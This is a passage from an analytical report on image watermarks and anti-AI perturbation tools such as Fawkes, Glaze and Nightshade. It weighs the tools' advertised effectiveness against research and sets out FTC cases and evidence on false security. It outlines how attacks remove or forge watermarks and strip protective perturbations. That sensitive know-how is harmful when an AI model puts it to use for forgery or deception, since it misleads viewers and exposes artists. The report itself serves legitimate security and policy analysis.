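where ‖*z*‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the numbers in the list and *α* sets how heavily the training penalises them. The network keeps the features that matter most to how the picture looks. The mark contributes almost nothing to appearance, so much of it disappears or ends up where the detector does not expect it.

DeMark cut average detection across eight watermarks from 100% to 32.9%. The eight included Stable Signature, Adobe's TrustMark and two versions of VINE, a watermark that ordinary image models had struggled to remove unless the attacker also cropped the image. They did not include Tree-Ring, StegaStamp or SynthID, though SynthID may also be vulnerable because it has the same general design as most of the eight.

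Song and colleagues also tried to defend the watermarks. They tried to restore the mark by enlarging attacked pictures with an upscaling model, but this reduced detection from 29.7% to 12.1%. Training the detector on attacked pictures and spreading the mark more thinly helped a little, raising detection from 25.1% to 35.8% on average.

General-purpose image models are catching up with specialised attacks here too. When Pleimling and colleagues tested the Tree-Ring watermark in February 2026, GPT-4o removed more marks than the specialised attack UnMarker did when UnMarker could not crop the image. With cropping, UnMarker did better, leaving 18% of the marks detectable compared with 56% for GPT-4o. They attribute this to Tree-Ring's signal being spread unevenly across the picture, which a future watermark might correct.

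*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (November 2026) proposes combining semantic and non-semantic watermarks to resist UnMarker, so that an adversary would have to disrupt an image at coarse and fine scales together. The full version of UnMarker already does this, so the benefit depends on how much more visible damage the adversary would have to do to the image.

Kassis and Hengartner doubt that any future watermark will be reliable. They argue that a mark strong enough to resist removal would either visibly alter pictures or make the generator's output less varied. Their experiments support this for the watermarks of the time, but the argument is not a mathematical proof. StegaStamp fell only narrowly below its threshold, and a company might accept a slightly more visible mark for better security.

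### Forged watermarks

An adversary can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photo to make it look AI-generated. A politician photographed taking a bribe could circulate a copy of the photo with a forged watermark and invite journalists to check it. *Reject and Report* (2026) links this to the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get from widespread knowledge that evidence can be faked.

An attacker may need only one marked picture to forge a watermark. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes two attacks by Müller and colleagues on Tree-Ring and a similar watermark, Gaussian Shading. Both exploit the mark's placement in the starting noise rather than in what the picture shows. In one attack, the adversary alters a genuine photo until the detector's estimate of its starting noise contains the mark from another picture. In the other, the adversary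 recovers the noise from a marked picture and uses it with a new prompt to generate a new image with the same mark. Neither attack requires the company's secret key. *Reject and Report* notes that a surrogate model is enough to carry them out.

Watermarks added after an image is generated are also vulnerable. Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, trained a model to detect watermarks using artificial patterns instead of real watermarks. By adjusting images to change the model's output, they could remove or forge watermarks, again starting from a single marked image. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes several kinds of forgery, including computing an adversarial example that makes a neural-network detector report a watermark that isn't there.

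An adversary can sometimes add an authentic watermark to a genuine photo without forging one. If a company marks everything its image editor produces, asking the editor for a trivial change to the photo should add the mark. The detector would then correctly indicate that an AI tool had processed the photo, but a viewer could easily conclude that the whole scene was invented.

Google trained SynthID to tie each mark to its picture, so that a mark copied onto another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also explored storing a fingerprint (a short numerical description) of every picture a company generates. The detector would accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint. That would block many forgeries, but storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so the company might have to delete older fingerprints.

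Other researchers are working on watermarks designed to resist forgery. *MetaSeal* cryptographically binds the mark to the picture's content. *Reject and Report* proposes a watermark that lets the company detect forgery. Otherwise, the company cannot know how often people attack its mark or which pictures they copy it from. Knowing this, the company could change its secret keys or warn social networks.

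### Generators that add no watermark

A detector also misses fakes that nobody has tampered with, because many generators add no watermark. When Google's public detector opened, it could recognise pictures only from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Support for Apple's models is due "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). When the detector was still open only to early testers, the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, explained that the tool looks for SynthID marks and cannot tell AI-generated content from other content.

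This gap gives adversaries an easier option than UnMarker or DeMark. They can use a generator that adds no mark, or run an open model on their own computer and switch the marking off. Either way, they lose no picture quality and need no attack. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that adversaries have to use the big companies' services because they cannot afford to train good generators themselves, but they can now download good open models such as FLUX.

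Even a picture from a participating company can mislead viewers if they rely on a chatbot to interpret it. Novak used Google's tools to generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly labeled Grimace as not real but described the rest as a real photo of the two men.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Companies that violate it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Watermarks are one way to comply, but the Act does not require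 them specifically.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and to offer the public a free tool to detect it. Under amendments passed in 2025, these requirements start on 2 August 2026. The public tool helps viewers, but it also means a provider can no longer protect its watermark by keeping the detector private.

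## What users were told about effectiveness

People who download Fawkes or Glaze are more likely to have seen the project's website, a university press release or a news story than the research paper. These accounts often disagreed, and some of the exaggeration came from sources other than reporters.

### Fawkes and the 100% figure

In their 2020 paper, Shan and colleagues reported the 100% success rate against Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ as an experimental result. On the project website, they wrote without that qualification that Fawkes "is 100% effective against state-of-the-art facial recognition models", according to the copy in Donestech's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*.

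The experiment used 32 test photos of one person. Even for that person, a perfect score doesn't prove that cloaks never fail. If a service recognised each cloaked photo with probability 0.09, or about one in eleven, it would still have a 0.91³² chance, about 5%, of missing all 32. The test gives even less information about other faces.

The University of Chicago's press office was slightly more careful. Its August 2020 release, *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, called the method "nearly 100 percent effective" but quoted co-developer Emily Wenger, who said the team had no delusions that it would solve all privacy violations. Shawn Shan also said in the release that Fawkes still works when a user's cloaked photos outnumber the uncloaked ones, and suggested that people with many photos online post more cloaked ones to improve the ratio. The team's own data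 contradicted his claim. In the paper, protection fell below 39% once uncloaked photos made up over 15% of the total, when cloaked photos still outnumbered them by more than five to one. The paper proposed a second online account that could raise protection, but Shan's advice in the release did not include it.

Ben Zhao's best-known statement from that month appeared in the trade publication ID Tech. He said that once cloaked photos have corrupted a model, "you are continuously protected no matter where you go or are seen". He may have meant that the protection works in front of any camera, which is true as long as the operator keeps the same model, but a reader could easily think he meant that the protection lasts. The paper had said that Fawkes was not future-proof, and Azure was recognising a cloaked user within five months.

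### Zhao's reply to Clearview

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, disputed the claims from the start. In a New York Times story republished by the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN, he said he had tried cloaked photos in his company's app and that Fawkes did not interfere with it. He added that Clearview could use cloaked photos to improve its system, and that it was almost certainly too late to deploy such a tool at scale.

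Ton-That had an obvious interest in saying so, and his test did not address Fawkes's main purpose, which is to stop systems from recognising later, unaltered photos. He had repeated an experiment by the reporter, who uploaded cloaked family photos to Facebook and found that it no longer tagged her. Both tests checked only whether a system recognised a cloaked photo. The cloaking that worked for the reporter also visibly distorted her photos because, according to ABS-CBN News' *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, Shan had made the changes as extreme as possible. The reporter's three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair and her husband a black eye.

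Zhao answered Ton-That in the university's press release. He compared training on cloaked photos to adversarial training, "which does not work against a poisoning attack", and argued that cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model because the company could not identify them.

The 2021 study showed this was wrong. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made their own cloaked photos for training, so they did not have to find any on the internet. The only labels they used in training were people's names, which were the same for cloaked and clean photos, so they didn't need to mark which photos were cloaked. The comparison with adversarial training also fails, because users can't adjust a cloak to the model after they post the photo.

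Zhao spoke before that study existed, but he already had reason to be cautious because a thoroughly hardened extractor had weakened the cloaks in his own paper.

He was right, however, that most of Clearview's billions of photos show other people and don't weaken a user's cloak. But he also said that a user's cloaked photos would in time outnumber the older ones, and that cloaking would then work as intended. The ratio matters little against a system that looks for the nearest match, because one uncloaked photo may be enough to identify the user.

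### What reporters kept and what they dropped

Some early coverage was more careful than the project website. Biometric Update's headline, *New face-cloaking tool 100 percent effective against Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ in testing*, specified that the result came from testing. IPS News' *Fawkes protects your identity from facial recognition systems, pixel by pixel* reported that ordinary cloaks had fooled Amazon only 34% of the time. It also said that Fawkes still caused misidentification at least 80% of the time when clean photos had leaked, but didn't mention that this figure depended on the second account. The New York Times quoted the face recognition pioneer Joseph Atick, who was "highly skeptical", and Wenger herself, who called technical protection a cat-and-mouse game.

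Coverage in 2026 was in some ways less informative. BGR repeated the 100% line and said the developers had "promptly patched" the problem with Azure, although an update could only help with photos users had not yet posted. BGR also described how the tool works backwards, telling readers that a system would fail to recognise them in a cloaked photo.

Đuđić (2026), in *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition*, drew on the BGR article and called Fawkes "a strong deterrent rather than a guarantee". She warned that it had not been updated since 2022 and that companies could train models to get around it. But her main doubt was that newer systems also use clues such as body shape and context. Readers learned that the program was old, but neither article mentioned the study showing that face recognition alone had been enough to defeat it in 2021.

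### LowKey and Photo Ninja

LowKey outperformed Fawkes in its developers' own comparison, but they made a weaker claim. The University of Maryland website says only that LowKey's filter "impedes" the use of photos in face recognition systems. That wording remains defensible because LowKey still raised the error rate of the model that defeated it.

DoNotPay, a subscription service, made much stronger claims about its photo filter, Photo Ninja. On its product page, *Photo Ninja*, the company named Clearview as a threat, said it could make photos "reverse-search-proof", and guaranteed that big search engines could not trace them. It also said that altered photos fooled Amazon's and Google's face recognition 99% of the time, according to ID Tech's *DoNotPay Fights Image Searches With New Photo Anonymization Tool* (2021). The company does not appear to have published the test behind that number.

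In the same report, chief executive Joshua Browder conceded that people's older, unaltered photos were "a significant limitation". He said Photo Ninja was meant to avoid Google's reverse image search and TinEye, a similar service. That is a much narrower purpose than the mention of Clearview suggests. TechCrunch's security editor, Zack Whittaker, tried Photo Ninja against Amazon's service and said it did not work, according to Biometric Update's *New facial recognition tools and defences for data and privacy protection*. His test was informal, but there is no better one in the public record.

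### Glaze's explanatory page in July 2026

As of July 2026, Glaze's developers gave users both a prominent warning and a misleading reassurance on the University of Chicago's explanatory page. They listed seven things a forger might try, including screenshots, cropping, compression, smoothing and added noise, and wrote that "None of those things break Glaze".

This roughly fits the evidence when each item on the list is used alone. In the 2024 user study, adding noise weakened Glaze only somewhat, but adding noise and then upscaling the picture removed much of the protection. A forger can combine the listed items with other tools, and the page's readers had no reason to suspect that this made a difference.

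The developers also wrote that an attacker would have difficulty without knowing exactly which "dimension" of the artwork Glaze had altered. Neither noisy upscaling nor BridgePure requires this knowledge.

Further down, the page says that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on the difficulty of making such a tool future-proof. It adds that Glaze does little to protect styles that image generators have already learned. Few commercial products display caveats like these. But the page says that a future algorithm might make Glaze fail, when existing algorithms had already done so, and it gives no failure rate.

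The page lists "two known attacks", IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. It leaves out BridgePure, which removed version 2.1's protection from one artist's paintings, and LightShed, presented in August 2025. These omissions are more likely due to neglect than concealment, since the page still calls Glaze 2.0 "the new update" although the download page offers version 2.2. Either way, an artist who visited the page in July 2026 would not have learned about BridgePure or LightShed from it.

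In interviews, the developers were often franker. Zhao told Document Journal (2023) that "Glaze is a band-aid", though he was talking about the wider problem of AI companies using art without permission, not about technical attacks. Shan said in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* that the tools were "far from future-proof" and that artists should not "blindly trust" them. He compared them to firewalls, which people use even though attackers can get past them. The comparison is too favorable to Glaze, because an artist can't repair the protection on a picture that a forger has already saved, whereas the owner of a firewall can repair it after a break-in.

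### Nightshade's warnings

Nightshade's warnings are more practical. The University of Chicago's user guide tells people to read about the tool's risks and limitations before using it, and the download page warns artists not to rely on it alone against imitators. In The Markup's November 2023 interview, *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*, Shan confirmed that it was too late to protect images companies had already scraped.

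He was less cautious about detection, saying the team had designed Nightshade so that poisoned pictures would be "very hard to separate" from clean ones. LightShed later detected nearly all of the poisoned ones. Neither the user guide nor the download page mentions that result.

It was easy to confuse poisoning a model with protecting a picture. PC Gamer's *New anti-AI tool 'poisons' generative models to protect artwork from unauthorized robo-Rembrandts* told readers that Nightshade promised to protect art from being used for training without permission, but it can't stop a company from training on a picture.

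Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* did better at warning readers about the tools' limits. Its subtitle called them "no forever fix", and it quoted Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at Waterloo who had not built them, making the same point. But it also reported that a few hundred images could retrain a generator to confuse cats with dogs, without mentioning how few clean images the researchers had used in that test.

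### The weakness that "cannot be easily patched"

The most sweeping technical claim was about DeFake, a voice protection tool related to AntiFake. Its developers entered it in a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contest. In their submission, *DeFake*, they wrote that it exploits a theoretical weakness of modern AI systems that "simply cannot be patched", and in a later paragraph that the weakness "cannot be easily patched".

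This is well supported as a statement about AI models in general. Researchers have failed for over a decade to build models that resist all adversarial examples. But a user needs the particular perturbation in a published recording to keep working, and an adversary can defeat it without fixing the model's general vulnerability. In the 2021 face study, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted that their CLIP model was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, yet it resisted most of the photos that LowKey had already altered.

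The developers had tested two methods of removing the perturbation and reported that filtering strong enough to break the protection also ruined the audio for cloning. De-AntiFake later overcame this problem for recordings protected with AntiFake by restoring the voice after filtering. Nobody appears to have published the same test on DeFake, but it works on the same principle as AntiFake.

The submission was addressed to contest judges, who were likely to read it critically. It also said that attacks and defences would keep evolving and that the developers could build new attacks into later versions. Like updates to Fawkes, later versions would not protect recordings that people had already posted.

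### What download counts measure

News stories and research papers alike use downloads as a sign of success.

| Tool | Date | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 3 August 2020 | nearly 100,000 |
| Fawkes | April 2021 | more than 500,000 |
| Fawkes | early May 2022 | more than 840,000 |
| Glaze | June 2023 | more than 740,000 |
| Nightshade | January 2024, first five days | more than 250,000 |
| Glaze and Nightshade combined | mid-2025 | more than 8.8 million |

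The last Fawkes figure comes from BGR, and the five-day Nightshade figure comes from The Week's *Nightshade: the 'data poisoning' tool boosting fightback against AI*. Early counts for Fawkes differed, with The New York Times reporting 50,000 at about the time the university reported nearly twice as many.

Download counts don't measure how many people use these tools, because one person may install several versions and another may never open the program. Adversaries also download the tools to make training pairs. The counts also miss artists who use WebGlaze, a website that has offered Glaze without installation since August 2023. Glaze's developers can't see how many pictures the installed program has processed, because they built it to run offline and send back nothing except checks for updates. This is good for privacy but means that nobody knows how many Glazed pictures exist.

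A cumulative download count does not fall when posted photos lose their protection. Fawkes gained about 340,000 downloads between April 2021 and May 2022, after it had stopped fooling Azure and while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues were showing how to defeat it. The critics also used download figures loosely, writing of "the 500,000 users" who had downloaded the first version and could not regain their privacy. This treats every download as a person with cloaked photos online.

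### Critics' headlines

The University of Waterloo titled its 2025 press release on UnMarker "Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes". Just below the title, it said the tool could remove "any" AI image watermark. Several paragraphs later, it reported that the method had worked "more than 50 per cent of the time" on different AI models.

The headline is too strong, because a watermark that survives in up to half of attacked pictures still exposes some fakes, and nearly all the fakes whose makers don't try to remove it. The number in the text understates the paper's results, in which UnMarker beat the detector on 57% to 100% of pictures, depending on the watermark. A headline saying that a new attack removes most invisible watermarks in tests would have been accurate and still alarming. The word "any" rests on an argument about how robust watermarks must work, because no team can test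 every watermark.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also went beyond what they had tested when they wrote that "any poisoning strategy" would fail to protect users' privacy. They had tested two tools. Their broader claim rests on their argument about who moves first and the assumption that face recognition keeps improving. They state that assumption in their conclusion, but readers who see only the title, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, won't learn of it.

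LightShed's developers made a safer claim. In the University of Cambridge's press release, Gardner (2025) quoted Hanna Foerster saying that creatives "are still at risk", which is true if even one attack works.

### What an accurate claim would contain

A claim about a protection tool should include at least the version, the adversary, the test date and the failure rate. For most of these tools, it should also include how much of the user's material was protected, because the results depend heavily on it.

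The Fawkes website could have said in one sentence that, in 2020 tests, three commercial services failed to recognise one person in any of 32 new photos, provided that every reference photo carried the stronger kind of cloak. By the following January, it would have needed to add that an updated Azure had recognised another cloaked user in all 31 test photos.

Glaze's developers could say that outside researchers tested version 1.1.1 in 2024 and found that a forger could remove much of its protection with noisy upscaling. They would have to add that nobody has published a failure rate for version 2.2. An artist might still use Glaze after reading this, but would have much more information to decide with than "None of those things break Glaze" provides.

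### Whether consumer law applies

The FTC, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, comes close to setting such a standard in its case against Workado. The company advertised its detector for AI-written text as over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), it had no competent and reliable evidence for this. The underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but customers submitted marketing text, and in tests the model was only around 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text. A cloak computed against one surrogate model can fail for much the same reason when the adversary uses a different one.

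Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) reports that the commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025. Workado must have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order covers detectors of AI-generated text, images and video. If the same rule applied to the makers of Fawkes, the timeliness requirement alone would make it hard for them to repeat a 2020 result in 2026.

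The FTC order binds only Workado, and because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is also still unsettled, according to the law firm Crowell's note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a face recognition company, is closer in substance because IntelliVision, like the makers of protection tools, promised that its product would withstand deliberate deception. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool its system.

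The FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which sold a photo cloak called Photo Ninja, but the complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* concerned the company's "robot lawyer" and related legal services and did not mention the cloak. The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). Those subscribers learned that the company had overstated its legal services, but DoNotPay had no reason to mention their photos in the notice.

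There appears to be no case, in the United States or elsewhere, over the advertised strength of a protective perturbation. The FTC Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce", so it would be awkward to apply to free university software such as Glaze, whose developers say they have no business model. Enforcement has also become less certain. *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the commission set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That plan calls for a review of all the agency's final orders and for changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr order restricted a service because customers might misuse it. The reasons given for setting it aside don't obviously apply to the Workado order, which concerned a number that the company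 could not support.

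## What false security cost users, and whether imperfect protection helps

Regulators have not tried to establish what people lost by trusting protection tools, and researchers have measured only part of it. Users clearly give up time and picture quality. It is much harder to show that the tools led people to share images they would otherwise have withheld, because people may never find out that someone has copied their face or style.

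### Time and picture quality

Shan and colleagues found that the first version of Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on a CPU. VentureBeat reported that version 2 ran 50% to 500% faster, depending on the computer, which would cut the CPU time to between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes.

Protecting a single image can take hours. For *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) applied the tools to 20 small digital drawings on a computer without a powerful graphics card. Glaze took two to three hours per drawing, and Nightshade took one. In *How "protected" are we?*, on the art-teaching site Proko, Liandro also described waiting several hours for one image. WebGlaze runs on the developers' computers instead, but it requires an invitation, which Januseva and Zarina found difficult to get.

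After every update, artists have to decide whether to process their images again. In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team wrote that artists would "re-glaze their images as needed". Re-glazing 100 pictures takes about 12 hours on a processor at the developers' original speed, or eight to twelve days at the speed in the Latvian study. Artists also have to replace every posted copy, and an internet archive may still hold the old version.

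Visible marks are a drawback, but many artists will accept them if they believe the protection works. In the Glaze survey, almost a third said they would post pictures altered at four times the recommended strength, which makes the changes obvious to anyone. More than 80% had already used visible watermarks or reduced the resolution of their pictures. Januseva and Zarina asked 71 people, including 45 artists, whether they would accept each tool's marks in return for its protection. For Mist, 79% accepted the default setting but only 49% accepted the strongest, mainly because the marks were too obvious. Only 38% would use Glaze's default setting, and the usual objection was that it protected too little.

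Perturbing a photo to protect it from AI editing may even leave the user worse off than doing nothing. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* suggests that the perturbation can make the edited picture follow the adversary's prompt more closely, because it gives the editor more freedom to change the original.

### Did people post what they would have withheld?

The most serious suspected harm is that the tools led people to post more online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that some privacy-conscious people may have put their photos online only because they trusted a cloak, and now have less privacy than before. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists. This is plausible, but neither study includes data on what people posted, and no published survey or interview study appears to have measured the effect. To measure it, researchers would need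 to compare what similar people post with and without a tool.

In the Glaze survey, 53% of artists who posted work online expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry, if they hadn't already. False security could therefore have led many artists to keep work online that they would otherwise have removed. An artist who kept posting because of Glaze was using it as intended, and would lose out only if the protection failed. However, the survey recorded plans, and nobody appears to have checked what those artists did next.

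*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) surveyed 203 artists and found that 83% had taken some action in response to AI-generated art. Of these, 71% used Glaze. Other common measures were posting less work and posting it at lower resolution, which suggests that at least some artists became more cautious. The published percentages don't show whether the people who used Glaze also posted less.

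That survey probably overstates how common Glaze is. Liu and colleagues recruited through artists' social and professional networks, and two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, had helped build Glaze. Of the 45 artists in the Latvian survey, only four used Glaze directly, and four used Cara, a social network that offers it. Two-thirds used no protection.

Older experiments give indirect support to the critics. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 132 students personal questions for what they described as a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk but had less control over whether their answers became public. They answered 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

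In a second experiment with 200 students, some participants learned that faculty members would also see the profiles. This made students more guarded, but the effect was much smaller when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of releasing information can distract people from what others might later do with it. They compare this to evidence that drivers who wear seat belts take more risks. A cloaking tool could have a similar effect, since the user controls the cloak but not the adversary's next model. But answering a questionnaire is very different from posting cloaked photos, and making publication certain is an unusual way to give people a sense of control.

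*Imago Obscura* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It tested a tool that finds private details in a photo and offers to blur or replace them. The 15 participants brought their own photos, including some they had decided not to share. After using the tool, they rated the privacy risk of the withheld photos more than two points lower on average, while their ratings for photos they had already shared hardly fell. Some said they felt more confident about sharing because they believed the tool had dealt with every risk, while others expected to share less because it had made them notice more risks. The test was small and did not record what anyone later posted.

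### What users think the tools do

The Glaze team wrote that "most/all artists today understand this is an ongoing battle", without citing a survey. Researchers have asked artists whether they want protection and whether they like the results, but apparently have not studied what users of Fawkes, Glaze or Nightshade believe these tools can prevent.

Some people value protection they do not fully trust. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) describes interviews with 17 people about what AI models can infer from social media videos. Many doubted that measures such as blurring would stop advanced AI, but two valued the comfort. One said, "I don't know if it's reliable, but psychologically it feels effective." The reporter Lauren Leffer likewise said in Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence* that Glaze and Nightshade offered artists "a little bit of peace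 of mind".

There is better evidence that artists will knowingly adopt an imperfect measure. Liu and colleagues asked about robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask automated crawlers to avoid certain pages, though crawlers can ignore it. Of the artists who had never heard of the file, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, yet 75% of those who understood a short explanation said they would probably use it. This supports the Glaze team's view that artists can cope with uncertainty. But these artists had just read an explanation of how the measure worked, and many users of protection tools have not.

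Liandro's post shows that even a conscientious user can misunderstand these tools. The artist had used both Glaze and Nightshade for about a year, assuming that they kept the work "somewhat safe" and that Nightshade made pictures unreadable to AI.

### Why users cannot check their own protection

Liandro tested this belief by applying Nightshade to a sketch of a young man running with a backpack and asking ChatGPT to describe it. ChatGPT described the man, his glasses and his hurry, and read the words "Where's the bus?" in the thought bubble. It got only the artist's signature wrong. Liandro began to doubt whether such tools were worth the effort.

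Nightshade is meant to corrupt a model that trains on many altered pictures, but ChatGPT was already trained and was given only one to describe. The accuracy of its description therefore could not show whether the poison would work in training, as another forum member pointed out in a reply.

Liandro also gave ChatGPT a Glazed sketch, asked for the Mona Lisa in the same style, and was not convinced that the protection worked. This test is closer to what an artist fears, but Glaze's makers designed the tool to disrupt fine-tuning, not copying from a single reference picture.

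A proper check means doing what a forger would do, so Januseva and Zarina fine-tuned an image generator on the 20 unprotected drawings, then on seven protected versions. Each round took about half an hour on a free online graphics card. They then asked their 71 respondents how closely the generated images resembled the originals, and compared the answers with automated similarity scores. The table shows some of the results, including the CLIP scores.

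| Training pictures | Similarity to the originals, rated by people | Similarity, rated by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 58.4% | 95.8% |
| Glaze, default | 50.9% | 95.4% |
| Glaze, high | 28.1% | 93.9% |
| Nightshade | 47.4% | 96.0% |
| Mist, default | 17.3% | 88.9% |

The automated scores would have been of little use to an artist working alone. CLIP barely distinguished high-strength Glaze from no protection, although people saw a large difference. The human ratings covered only one artist's style and a forger who made no attempt to remove the perturbation, so an artist who repeated the experiment would learn nothing about a forger who uses an upscaler. Januseva and Zarina recommend Mist based on the experiment's results, but purification had already removed much of Mist's protection in the 2024 user study.

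### Is weak protection worse than none?

Hönig and colleagues argued that insecure tools may leave artists worse off than if they had gone without protection and been more cautious, and that widely publicised tools need exceptionally strong evidence behind them. Whether a tool does harm therefore depends on how people respond to it. The Glaze team summarised its critics' position more broadly, as saying that nobody should release imperfect tools and that imperfect protection is worse than none.

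Simple arithmetic shows how much behaviour matters. Suppose a tool reduces the chance that someone misuses any given picture by a fraction *e*, and the artist responds by posting a fraction *k* more pictures. The expected number of misused pictures falls only if

(1 − *e*)(1 + *k*) < 1.

If a tool prevents 20% of misuse, an artist who used to post 10 unprotected pictures and now posts 12 protected ones faces less expected misuse than before, since 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. At 13 pictures, the expected misuse is higher than before, since 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. An artist who would have posted the same 10 pictures anyway benefits from even a weak tool, apart from the time it takes to apply and the marks it leaves on the pictures. An artist who would have posted nothing without the tool is now exposed to some misuse. The calculation suits artwork better than faces or voices, because an adversary may need only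 a single photo or clip.

Many artists have to post their work anyway. Of the artists in the Glaze survey who expected to cut back their online work, 55% believed this would significantly affect their careers. Januseva and Zarina give the example of the Latvian illustrator Paula Bobrova, who got work on the Oscar-winning animated film *Flow* after its makers found her on Instagram. An artist like her could lose work by following advice to stay offline, and the critics' comparison with a more cautious artist is less relevant to her.

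### How far the antivirus comparison goes

The Glaze team defended imperfect tools by pointing to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which sometimes fail but still leave people better off. The team added that artists suffer harm every day and that a tool can help a great deal even if somebody eventually breaks it.

The comparison works for pictures that an artist has not yet posted, because an updated Glaze can protect them just as an updated scanner can protect a computer from new viruses. But no update can protect a picture that a forger has already saved, whereas a scanner stays on the computer it protects. Users of spam filters can also see and report the junk that gets through, while artists get no such signal when Glaze fails.

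How much the old copies matter depends on what they show. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. Stolen copies of old work may therefore matter less over time to roughly 40% of artists. This reasoning applies less to photos protected with Fawkes, because people's faces change slowly.

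### Who gives up, and who doesn't

Even a breakable tool could deter people who want a quick result. In the 2024 user study, Glaze made imitations worse when the forger did not try to get around it. Somebody making pictures for fun might then give up, or imitate an artist who does not use Glaze. Switching targets helps the artist who uses the tool but not artists as a group.

Hönig and colleagues reply that their attacks needed only ordinary tools that predated the protections, so even unskilled forgers could have used them from the start. No study appears to have measured how often real forgers try to defeat the protections, but some do. Shan and colleagues reported that several groups had attacked Glaze within three months of its release, including one that repeatedly smoothed the pictures.

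A single determined forger can also supply many casual ones. Januseva and Zarina describe a model on CivitAI, a site where people share customised image generators, that imitates the American comic artist Evan Stanley. Its maker said that commissions were too expensive and that the model gave others a free alternative. People had downloaded it almost a thousand times and generated more than 62,000 images with it. There is no indication that Stanley had used Glaze. If she had, one person would have needed to defeat it once, and everyone else could have used the result without noticing the protection. Protection is therefore more likely to deter someone who wants to edit a stranger's photo than a community that shares its models.

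The tools may have value beyond protecting files. Brown Political Review agrees with critics that false security may lead artists to share work they would otherwise have withheld, but argues that Glaze and Nightshade also unite artists. It quotes Cara's founder, Jingna Zhang, who called Glaze the "very first step in people coming together to build tools to help artists". Jinghui Chen, who helped to develop the IMPRESS attack, told ABC News that he too saw such tools as a first step, although he expected them to weaken as AI improved.

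### Disclosure and closed code

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about their results before publishing them. They also shared their attack code with the Glaze team, which thanked them publicly for the early warning.

Early disclosure helps users less here than it does with ordinary software, where developers can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. Artists with older pictures online needed a warning so they could decide whether to take them down, which is a reason to publish such attacks promptly, even if publication also teaches forgers. *BlurGuard* (2025), which presents a newer protection, acknowledges that it carries the same risk because it had to show how existing protections fail.

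Researchers have handled the risk differently. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published the code for their experiments, while LightShed's developers release theirs only on request. Phillip Rieger, one of the developers, told Fast Company Middle East that they had not intended "a real attack, neither against the tools nor against the artists".

Keeping Glaze's code closed may slow down someone who wants to study the algorithm in detail, but it did not stop noisy upscaling or BridgePure, which work without the code. The secrecy hinders independent researchers more, because they cannot easily find out why one picture keeps its protection and another loses it.

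Artists' reluctance to join the critical study had a similar effect, because it kept the people best able to judge an imitation out of the most thorough independent test. They may understandably not have wanted to help expose weaknesses in a tool they rely on.

### Alternatives and the evidence for them

Both sides consider protections other than perturbations. Hönig and colleagues call for better non-technical protections but don't specify any. Members of the Glaze team have studied ways to stop AI companies from collecting pictures. If this works, it avoids the main weakness of perturbations, because the company never gets a copy to attack later.

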